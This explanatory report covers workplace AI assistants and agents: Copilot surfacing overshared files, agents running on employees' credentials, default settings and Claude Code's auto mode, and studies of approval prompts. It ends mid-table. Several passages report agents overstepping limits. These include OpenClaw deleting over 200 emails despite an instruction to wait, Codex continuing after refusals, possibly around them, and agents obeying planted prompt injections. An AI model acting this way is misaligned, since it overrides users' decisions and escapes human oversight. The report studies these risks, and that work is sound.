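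Microsoft 365 Copilot works under the work account Brenda is already signed in to. When she makes a request, it searches the company's email, chats and documents for relevant material and returns only what she has permission to view. The search can match meaning as well as exact words, so a request about goals may bring up a document on future roles even if it never uses the word "goals". Copilot then adds the most relevant passages to her request and sends everything to a language model, which writes the answer.

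The sketch exaggerates by having Copilot reach every file on the company's SharePoint site, the part of Microsoft 365 where organisations store shared documents. The permission check would exclude any file that Brenda's own account can't open. But the check can only establish whether her account has access, not whether the person who wrote the restructuring plan wanted her to read it.

Brenda might have got that access years earlier. Suppose that in 2023 a manager in human resources made a spreadsheet of desk moves, created a link that would work for anyone in the company, and posted it in a chat with forty people. Brenda clicked on it to find her new desk. Three years later the manager needed a table with everyone's name and job title, so he renamed the old spreadsheet and turned it into the restructuring plan. The link still works, and Brenda still has access. She would never have searched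 for the plan, because she didn't know that it existed. Copilot can find it anyway, and the file is an excellent match for her request because it contains her name, her role and the first quarter.

Microsoft explains in its help pages that creating a company-wide link doesn't by itself put the file into everyone's search results or Copilot answers. A person gains access by opening the link, or in some cases by receiving it in an email or chat. A file shared with a group that contains all staff is more exposed, because everyone in the group has access from the start. An old link may still be a security risk if hundreds of people opened it and forgot about it, though not every old link is.

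Copilot works as Microsoft designed it in this example. It shows Brenda only what she could have opened herself, as Microsoft promises. An employee who hears that promise may well think confidential files are safe, but it means only that Copilot follows the company's existing permissions.

### Why old permissions matter more with an assistant

The permissions existed before AI assistants, but the chance that anyone would stumble on a particular file was tiny. Simon Azzopardi, chief executive of CoreView, another company that sells governance software for Microsoft 365, is therefore only partly right when he argues that the risk was always there and that AI has made it visible. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, points out in John's article that the designers of permission systems counted on friction to deter curious people, and that agents don't get tired or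 frustrated.

A rough calculation shows how much that friction could be worth:

expected discoveries per year = people who can open the file × chance that each comes across it in a year

A company might mistakenly give 2,000 employees access to a salary file. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of finding it while browsing, the company can expect one discovery every five years. If an AI assistant raises that chance to 1 in 200, the company can expect ten a year. These numbers are invented; nobody seems to have published real ones. The assistant makes each employee fifty times more likely to find the file, even though its permissions haven't changed. Restricting access to the five people who need the file would remove nearly all the risk in either case.

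There is little evidence on how often AI agents reveal material information to employees who shouldn't have access to it. Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen "many cases" of this, but he gives no count, and Zenity sells protection against it. Microsoft has less reason to exaggerate. It calls oversharing one of the most common risks companies run into when they introduce Copilot, and it publishes a plan for cleaning up permissions.

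Syskit's survey gives some idea of how much there is to clean up: 41% of organisations had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions, 35% said that former employees' files remained available to active users, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". These figures don't measure oversharing directly, because a large organisation will have some files that everyone is supposed to read, such as the holiday policy. The finding about ownership is more worrying, because nobody is likely to review the permissions on a file without an owner, and 47% named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern.

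Wide access can also make answers less accurate. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes someone who runs IT operations at a mid-sized company, where an agent with overly broad permissions pulled data from the wrong system. This caused inaccurate reporting that took staff a while to trace. Similarly, an assistant that can open ten years of files can quote a travel policy the company replaced in 2019, and the quotation will look as authoritative as one from the current policy.

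### When Copilot's own safeguards failed

Besides setting file permissions, companies can label emails and documents as confidential and set data loss prevention rules, which block software from handling labelled material in certain ways. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite rules meant to prevent it. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

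This leak was smaller than it may sound, because the emails were in the users' own folders and Copilot was summarising messages they could already read. But their employers had decided that Copilot shouldn't process those messages at all, and for a time it did. A user who saw "Confidential" at the top of a draft couldn't tell that the rule behind the label wasn't working.

In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that requires no action from the victim. Such attacks are especially hard for users to learn from, because users do nothing they could later recognise as a mistake.

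Faults like these don't show that Copilot is less secure than its rivals. Researchers look hardest at the most widely used products, and a supplier that announces its errors will appear to have more of them than one that doesn't.

### Agents that run on an employee's account

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches with that employee's permissions. An agent that someone builds in a sales system or project tracker often keeps using its builder's access instead. According to Nudge Security, some platforms give each agent its own account, but many agents run on their creator's OAuth grant or API key (a password that one program uses to connect to another), or on a shared team connection.

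An agent that runs under a sales manager's account can reach whatever she can. If she lets her team use it, they may get answers drawn from files they can't open themselves. If she moves to another department, the agent may keep its access. The company's logs also attribute the agent's actions to her, so an investigator who finds that her account downloaded a customer list at three in the morning can't easily tell whether she or the agent did it.

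Among the organisations in Nudge Security's data that had any agents, the median number was seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had agents on at least two, each with its own way of setting permissions. These companies had already bought a product for finding AI tools, so they may use more AI than most, or worry about it more. But the data records what employees connected, which makes it better evidence of behaviour than a questionnaire.

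In May and June 2026, the password company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms about AI agents. Help Net Security reports that 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information, and that at about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data beyond what anyone had approved. Forty per cent of developers gave agents persistent access, which stays live after the task ends. Such access makes prompt injection more dangerous, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can open everything the agent can. Forty-seven per cent of the developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output.

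1Password also reports that a third of the developers who used agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to "non-human identities" with too many privileges. That category includes ordinary automated accounts, such as one that runs a nightly backup, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI agents cause breaches.

Microsoft describes similar problems in its 2026 Digital Defense Report, where it warns of agents that accumulate access "that's rarely revoked" and of companies that lose count of their agents. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* discusses the report from a legal point of view. When it announced the general release of Agent 365, Microsoft (2026) cautioned that a helpful workflow could turn into oversharing "in seconds".

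### Cautious leaders and less cautious employees

In a CoreView survey of security leaders, reported in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026), two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment. Of the respondents in those organisations, 73% said the reason was that Copilot might surface confidential internal information. That is about half of everyone surveyed. Three-quarters of top executives said they had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView interprets this as greater caution at the top, but executives also have more power to stop a project. Palmer doesn't give the number of respondents, and the survey groups a month's postponement with a cancellation.

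Employees seem to worry less. For *Misplaced Trust*, the password-manager company Dashlane surveyed 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the United States, Britain and France. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Fifth of UK Employees Share Passwords with AI* gives the results for 1,000 British workers. Only a quarter said they always considered security risks when using an AI agent at work. Nineteen per cent had shared a password, API key or other login with an AI tool or agent, and 37% said they would be willing to lend a new tool their login after a week. Fifteen per cent had given a tool access to a file, system or account and later discovered that it shouldn't have had that access. Nearly half of that group said the access was still active.

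Dashlane calls this the "AI Colleague Effect", on the theory that people trust software as they would a colleague. The name is a poor fit for one of its own results, because 23% of the workers surveyed had given an AI tool sensitive information that they wouldn't normally share with a colleague, a website or another work system. Some of them may think of the text box as more like a private notebook. The survey didn't test why people shared the information, so it can't settle this.

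In an American survey of 1,005 employees at companies with 500 or more staff, 31% said they had entered login details or API keys into AI. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports the results. The sponsor, Zapier, sells software that connects AI to other business tools. The 79% in the headline is less alarming than it looks because it includes people who had entered a customer's name, and Zapier accepts that some of this is legitimate work. The gap between the 31% and Dashlane's 19% is probably weak evidence of a difference between the two countries, because the companies asked different questions of different groups.

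These surveys are weak evidence that integration causes misplaced trust because, as reported, none of them compares employees who use a built-in assistant with employees who use a separate one. Half of Zapier's respondents had ignored their workplace's AI restrictions, which is some evidence against a strong version of the idea, since employees who relied heavily on their employer's approval would presumably avoid forbidden tools. Approval may reassure hesitant employees but have little effect on those who had already decided to use AI.

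Security leaders are wary of Copilot, but they say they are very confident in their own oversight. The table shows that confidence alongside other answers from the same surveys.

| Survey | What security or IT leaders said | What else respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Syskit, US and UK | 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what they could reach | 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access |
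| Syskit, US and UK | 83% said that they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment | 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour; 55% would need a day or longer |
| Dashlane, UK | 92% were confident that they knew about every agent in their organisation | 25% of employees used AI tools that their employer didn't know about |

The second row is the most troubling, because leaders who need a day to find out who can open a file can't already know "exactly" who can open it. The third is less of a contradiction than it appears, because a leader might know about every agent on the company's systems without knowing that someone in accounts pastes figures into a chatbot on their phone. Every sponsor in the table chose its survey's questions and sells a remedy for the problem the survey found.

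### Protection that a personal account lacks

An employee may have good reason to trust the built-in assistant more than a personal chatbot account. Microsoft states that it doesn't use the prompts, answers and company data that pass through Microsoft 365 Copilot to train the underlying models, and a business customer has a contract it can enforce. With a personal account, the terms are between the employee and the supplier, and they may allow training unless the employee finds the setting that turns it off. The employer also can't search the account's history after a leak or close the account when the employee leaves.

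A personal account has one security advantage, because it can usually reach only what its owner pastes, uploads or connects. Brenda's own chatbot would not have had access to the restructuring plan. A built-in assistant can therefore protect a company's data better from outsiders but also expose more of it to colleagues. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the company has set its file permissions, which employees cannot judge.

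Integration can also give agents proper access controls. ITPro's *Microsoft ramps up zero trust capabilities amid agentic AI push* describes a system Microsoft announced in May 2025 that automatically assigns an identity to every agent built with two of the company's development tools. An employer can then restrict what an agent opens, and switch it off without locking out the employee who made it. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), a Japanese report, describes a further plan, announced in October 2026, to give agents only the permissions a task requires and withdraw those permissions when the task changes or ends. If an instruction hidden in a document made an expenses agent start doing something unrelated to expenses, the agent might still be able to read data but not change anything.

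These are descriptions of what the products are meant to do, and independent tests of how well they work would be more persuasive. Companies also have to use the products. A year and a half after Microsoft's first announcement, Nudge Security was still finding many agents running on employees' own credentials, though it looked at platforms from many suppliers, not just Microsoft's. In Syskit's survey, 9% of respondents let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it.

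Too much caution can also put company data at risk. Among Zapier's respondents who used personal AI accounts for work, 39% said that getting a tool from their employer was too difficult or slow, and 33% said that their employer's tools didn't meet their needs. If a company postpones Copilot for a year to protect its files, employees may put some of the files' contents into personal accounts while they wait. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that they preferred the interface or experience of their own tools. A clumsy design can therefore lead people to avoid the better-protected tool, even if they have no doubts about its security.

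Microsoft has warned customers against trusting AI agents just because they run inside the organisation. On 19 October 2026 Hayete Gallot, who leads its security business, published a post called "Securing the agentic insider". According to The Tribune's *AI agents can pose insider security risks even without being hacked*, she wrote that organisations had focused on outside threats while implicitly trusting the agents within their own systems. She described those agents as "frequently overprivileged" and argued that they could cause harm without an attacker. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quotes her as saying that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whichever company makes them.

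Microsoft announced new products for supervising agents on the same day, so the warning also promoted those products. But Microsoft sells agents too, and telling customers that the models inside them are untrustworthy isn't obviously in its interest. Gallot's remark about implicit trust is a judgement from someone who deals with many large companies, and the press accounts give no data to support it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* reports that her colleague Nadim Abdo argued in a companion post that the controls on a model should sit outside it, where the model can't tamper with them. Employees can't see controls placed there either, and the Copilot panel may look the same whether or not their employer has switched them on.

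## How default settings guide what users accept

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. Suppliers have to pick one for every optional feature, and for an AI agent the default can determine whether the agent asks before deleting a file or sending an email. Many users never look at the setting, so they end up with the supplier's choice.

### Effort, advice and the starting point

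In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) describe three ways a default can affect what people choose. Changing it takes effort, people read it as advice from whoever set it, and it becomes the point from which they judge the alternatives. Suppose a meeting assistant records by default. An employee might leave recording on because the switch is three menus deep, or because she assumes the supplier recommends it. She might also feel that switching it off means losing her notes. If recording had been off by default, she might have thought first about the privacy she would lose by switching it on.

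In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested whether people treat defaults as advice in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that people took the default to be a recommendation. This is often a reasonable inference, because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal what the policymaker favours. But a software supplier may favour a setting because it raises usage or cuts support calls. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Employees should therefore be more likely to accept a default from a company they trust, so trust transfer can also influence them through defaults.

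Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, more than half of them in a single study. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where people had a yes-or-no choice. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. The width of the confidence interval implies that the true effect has a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 across settings, nearly as large as the average effect. The search for studies ended in May 2017, before today's AI assistants existed, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular AI setting.

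Defaults had larger effects when their design seemed to convey advice or represent the status quo. The effort needed to switch made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it. Outside experiments, that effort can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

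Time pressure may matter too. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) found that defaults had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had more time. An employee who sees a settings notice in the middle of a task is probably in a hurry.

### Keeping a setting without trusting it

Suppose that 30% of employees use an AI feature when it arrives off, and 57% use it when it arrives on. (The 30% is invented, but the gap matches the average in the meta-analysis.) If nobody reacts against a default by doing the opposite, then

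share who keep whatever they get = share using it when it arrives on − share using it when it arrives off = 57% − 30% = 27%

When the feature is on by default, 27 of its 57 users, or nearly half, would not have turned it on themselves. A supplier that took 57% adoption as a sign of trust would be wrong about many of them. Keeping a setting is a form of reliance, and trust is only one possible reason for it. An employee may not know the setting exists or may lack permission to change it. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by asking employees which setting is active before asking whether they trust it.

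The reason people stick with a default also affects which default is best. Goldin and Reck show in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2020) that a planner can't work out the best policy without knowing whether a default effect reflects what people want or a mistake. Depending on which it is, the planner should either set the default that the fewest people would need to change or get people to choose for themselves.

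### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs shell commands, which can do anything from starting a test to erasing a folder. By default, it originally asked the user before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026) called that default "purposefully conservative" and introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Reading files and editing them in the project folder mostly go ahead without review. The classifier checks most other actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

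At launch, Claude Code's auto mode was available only on the Team plan, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In early June, customers who used Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud still had to opt in by setting a variable, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

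| Date in 2026 | Customers | How a new session starts if nobody has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | All | Asks before each file write and shell command |
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team plans | Automated review |
| 14 August | Enterprise plans, the API and cloud providers | Still asks; automated review is opt-in |
| By early October | Every plan and provider, in the terminal and the VS Code editor | Automated review |
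| Late October | Pro, Max and Team plans, in most other Claude apps | Automated review |

Anthropic had delayed the change for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review it. In October it promised to email them before auto mode became the default for their organisations in its other apps. In late November, Anthropic's documentation still listed auto mode as the default for Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. However, organisations that use the company's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in manual mode. Unattended runs started by a script also use manual mode, and Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for approval in advance.

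People who had already saved a different default kept it, although Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Everyone else moved to auto mode and saw a notice, unless an administrator had fixed the setting. This protected saved choices, but developers who liked the old prompts had no reason to save a preference for them, because the prompts appeared anyway. Their settings looked the same as those of users who had never thought about the choice.

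Anthropic also changed what it compared auto mode with. In March, it presented auto mode as safer than running with no checks and recommended using it in isolated environments. By August, it was comparing auto mode with human approval, citing an experiment in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. It still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

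### What users had already changed

Many users had weakened the cautious default before Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

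Some of these changes were probably sensible. A developer who turns off the prompts for a command that only runs a project's tests takes little risk. The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for many of them, and some may have been working on isolated machines where an agent can do little damage.

The broad rules are more worrying. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A developer may write an interpreter rule so that the agent can run a test, but the rule also lets the agent use Python to delete the project or upload it. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all users or only those with rules. If they cover only users with rules, about 24% of all users had rules this broad.

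Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. A developer who returns to manual mode to be more careful may therefore get less review of Python commands than auto mode provided.

Most defaults last because ignoring them takes no effort, and an employee can forget about a pension contribution for years. Users who kept Claude Code's default manual mode, however, had to answer repeated prompts, and clicking "don't ask again" stopped some of them. In *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues argue that a badly fitting savings default can help people who procrastinate, because it pushes them to opt out sooner. Claude Code's prompts probably gave users a similar push, but the quickest ways to stop the prompts reduced users' protection.

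Anthropic's figures don't show why people changed their settings, and the company had a commercial interest in a mode that lets its agent work for longer. But the figures record what people did, and they fit the view that users are more likely to override a cautious default when it keeps interrupting their work. Even so, 38% of users had neither clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command nor used bypass mode. Developers change settings more readily than most office workers, who might keep a cautious default for longer in an email assistant.

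### Standing permissions without a preset answer

People also grant standing permissions when no answer is preset. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to help train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with tools such as a travel-booking service. They could say yes or no for that occasion, or choose "always share" or "never share".

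Wu and colleagues report that 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. In the same paragraph, they report that 82.8% let the agent share data automatically at least once. This appears to be the same measure, and later figures are consistent with the lower number. The 95.1% may include people whose only standing answer was "never share". Neither percentage is very surprising, because participants chose "always share" in about a third of all decisions, and almost anyone answering at that rate would pick it at least once in 20 scenarios. The researchers had also asked participants to train an assistant to make these decisions automatically, which encourages standing answers.

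In five scenarios, the researchers included data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly thought it was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time and chose "always share" in 30% of cases, which could extend the mistake to later requests. When they recognised that it was unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time. Participants took some account of sensitivity, choosing "always share" in 56% of decisions about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. The requests were imaginary, though, and participants might be more careful with their real bank details.

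The answers a tool offers can steer people even if none is preset. Wu and colleagues took their answer options from OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users adapt for particular purposes, but added "never share" because OpenAI didn't offer it. Without that option, someone who wants the questions to stop has to agree to share.

### Vendor, administrator and employee

When a company uses an AI tool, the vendor sets the built-in default, an administrator can override it for everyone, and employees can adjust whatever the administrator leaves open. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes this arrangement in Claude Code. A project's files can also include settings, but they can't start a session in auto mode or bypass mode, because a stranger could then loosen a developer's protection by publishing code for them to download.

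Employees, administrators and vendors each have a reason to think that someone else has assessed the risk. An employee who finds automated review already on may suppose that the IT department chose it, even if nobody there has opened the settings. The administrator may have kept the default because the vendor tested it. The vendor may reason that administrators know their own systems and can turn the feature off. These assumptions are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are. Many companies in Syskit's survey hadn't thoroughly reviewed permissions first, so employees may often assume that administrators made checks they never made.

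The vendor, the administrator and the employee can all miss the same risk. According to Anthropic, one of the classifier's rules in auto mode blocks access to sensitive data locations that a company has listed. If nobody lists the payroll server, this rule doesn't protect it, although other rules may still stop some harmful actions. The vendor doesn't know where the company keeps its payroll data, the administrator may assume that the built-in rules cover it, and the employee sees only that auto mode is on.

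The change of default also reversed what happened when an administrator did nothing. In March, a company didn't get auto mode unless its Team administrator turned it on, but by November nearly everyone started in it unless an administrator intervened.

Employees may have little chance to notice such decisions. According to Anthropic's release notes, settings that an administrator distributes through Anthropic's servers have applied to Team and Enterprise accounts without an approval prompt since 31 October. Updates can also change what an existing choice allows. On 9 November, Anthropic let mods (extensions that Claude can write to change how Claude Code works) turn on in auto mode without asking. A developer who had accepted auto mode in August therefore allowed more without making a new decision. An update on 30 October had instead tightened permissions by making Claude's file tools ask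 before editing the local copy of an organisation's managed settings.

### Protection, consent and workarounds

Anthropic's other products have different defaults. In October it let Claude answer in Slack channels that a company shares with another organisation, but the feature stays off until an owner or administrator allows it. The case for caution is strong, because people outside the company could question the assistant and read its replies. Since 4 November, a setup tool in Managed Agents, the company's service for building agents, has applied automated review to a new agent's built-in tools by default. Users can opt out by saying "run without asking". Automated review is therefore looser than the old default in Claude Code, but in Managed Agents it adds protection compared with letting the tools run without asking.

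A cautious default protects people who never look at the settings and requires somebody to decide before an agent gets more freedom. But if it interrupts too much work, people find ways around it that their employer may not see. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Gusto's team reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial. The company regards this as evidence that the classifier is having a real effect, but the count doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though these users may have been more productive to begin with.

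An invented example shows how workarounds can outweigh a safer default. Suppose that careful manual review leads to one serious accident per 1,000 sessions, automated review to three, and no checks at all to ten. If manual review is the default and a quarter of sessions bypass it, then

accidents per 1,000 sessions = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25

Automated review would do slightly better on average if everyone kept it, even though manual review is the safest mode for careful users. Manual review would be the better default if fewer than about 22% of sessions bypassed the checks. Making automated review the default also raises a question of consent, because people who used to read every prompt would go from one accident per 1,000 sessions to three unless they noticed the change and switched back.

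## Whether approval prompts make users check an agent's actions

Many people who keep permission prompts don't read them carefully, and some who do still approve actions they wouldn't want. The earlier comparison of manual and automated review assumed careful reading.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a customer the final quote. The agent asks for permission to email "quote_final.xlsx", which has a second sheet listing the company's profit margins. To stop the email, the employee has to notice the prompt, understand that sending the file would reveal the margins, compare that with what she asked for, and refuse. If she managed each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, she would stop about 41% of such emails (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

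### Where each step can fail

Users can't check an action beforehand if the agent never asks for approval. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails without asking. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a post in which she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue called moving it to the real one a "rookie mistake".

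OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent ignored Yue's commands. But her instruction was only text for the model to read, and a model can misread or lose text. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", where an agent may replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary that can leave out an instruction. A permission prompt is safer if software outside the model blocks the deletion until somebody clicks to approve it.

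A user who reads every word of an approval prompt may still not understand what approving it will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only the agent's earlier steps show that the file contains data the user said not to send.

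Hossain and colleagues tested such cases on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. When a conventional prompt briefly described the next action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly. Adding the exact details of the action cut unsafe approvals to 43.3%. A version that also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps cut them to 32.5% and raised comprehension to 77%. That version let participants compare the action with the request on screen, which the conventional prompt required them to do from memory.

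These participants also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests (87.5%, down from 91.7%), so some of the improvement came from greater reluctance to approve anything. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, and response bias (c) moved from about −0.75 to −0.35. Decisions also took longer with the fuller version, with a median of 39 seconds instead of 16. Only 20 people used each version, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

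Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. One had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Agents often try another method when a user blocks one, which helps if the user objected to a particular command but not if they objected to the result.

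### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is the fall in attention to a warning or prompt as it is repeated. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review, describes brain scans in which the response of visual areas was already weaker the second time a person saw a security warning, and kept falling with each repetition. Attention partly recovered after a period without warnings.

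People who pay less attention to a warning don't necessarily make worse decisions, because they may recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still respond correctly. One field experiment measured responses over three weeks, as 102 students at an American university installed apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The students first passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and then saw about five permission warnings each weekday. Students whose warnings always had the same design refused 87% of forbidden requests at the start and 55% at the end.

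The students remembered which permissions were dangerous. Afterwards they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. But nothing bad had happened to anyone who accepted a forbidden permission, so some may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were false alarms. The experiment can't fully separate this explanation from inattention.

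*Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to an agent's prompts, in which participants answered the same pop-up many times before the researchers changed some of its text to see who noticed. But habituation experiments don't always replicate. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) reports that Busse and colleagues repeated one in 2019 with money at stake and could not reproduce the original data. This is a reason not to assume that attention always falls at the same rate, but it doesn't show that money prevents habituation, because the replication also changed the statistical test and other details.

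### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic reported a much larger test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which Claude Code asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving the prompt did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behaviour the researchers were studying.

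Only 143 of the 1,053 refused the dangerous command, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused.

Habituation would predict the fall from 17% to 5%, but the fall may overstate the effect because Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. If that depended on elapsed time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would include more people who click quickly. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. These testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or never intended to read the prompts.

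Anthropic ran the study to support Claude Code's new default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. Someone who approves a deletion there might hesitate if the folder held a year of work. Knowing they were being evaluated would normally make people more careful, but testers who thought the study was about their coding may have hurried through the prompts to get back to writing code.

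Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their d′ can't be calculated. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands too, they weren't telling safe commands from unsafe ones at all. If they refused 3% of safe commands, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is weak but better than guessing.

The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The figure for automated review was 2.4%. This suggests that people fail to stop some harmful actions outside the laboratory too. The comparison doesn't establish how much better the automated reviewer is, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different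 work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click without reading. A calculation shows why the rate is poor evidence for that. If b is the share of actions that are dangerous, H the share of safe actions that a user approves and F the share of dangerous ones, then

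approval rate = (1 − b) × H + b × F

Suppose that one action in 100 is dangerous. The table shows what three reviewers would do with 10,000 actions.

| Reviewer | Safe actions approved (of 9,900) | Dangerous actions approved (of 100) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9,900 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves every safe action, catches 13.6% of dangerous ones | 9,900 | 86 | 99.86% |
| Refuses 3% of actions at random | 9,603 | 97 | 97% |

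The perfect reviewer lets through no dangerous actions and the poor one lets through 86, yet their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. The reviewer who refuses at random has the lowest approval rate of the three and provides the least protection. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. It could also rise because the agent has improved and proposes fewer bad commands.

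Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. This shows that the same product can get people to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. To find out whether users read plans more carefully, someone would have to put the same dangerous step into both a plan and an approval prompt and compare how often users caught it.

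### When people set their own rules

If people tire of answering prompts, they could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 actions, and the other seven went beyond the request, including reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

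One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. A third group first chose whether to allow, be asked each time about or never allow actions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. All other actions ran automatically.

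| Design | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
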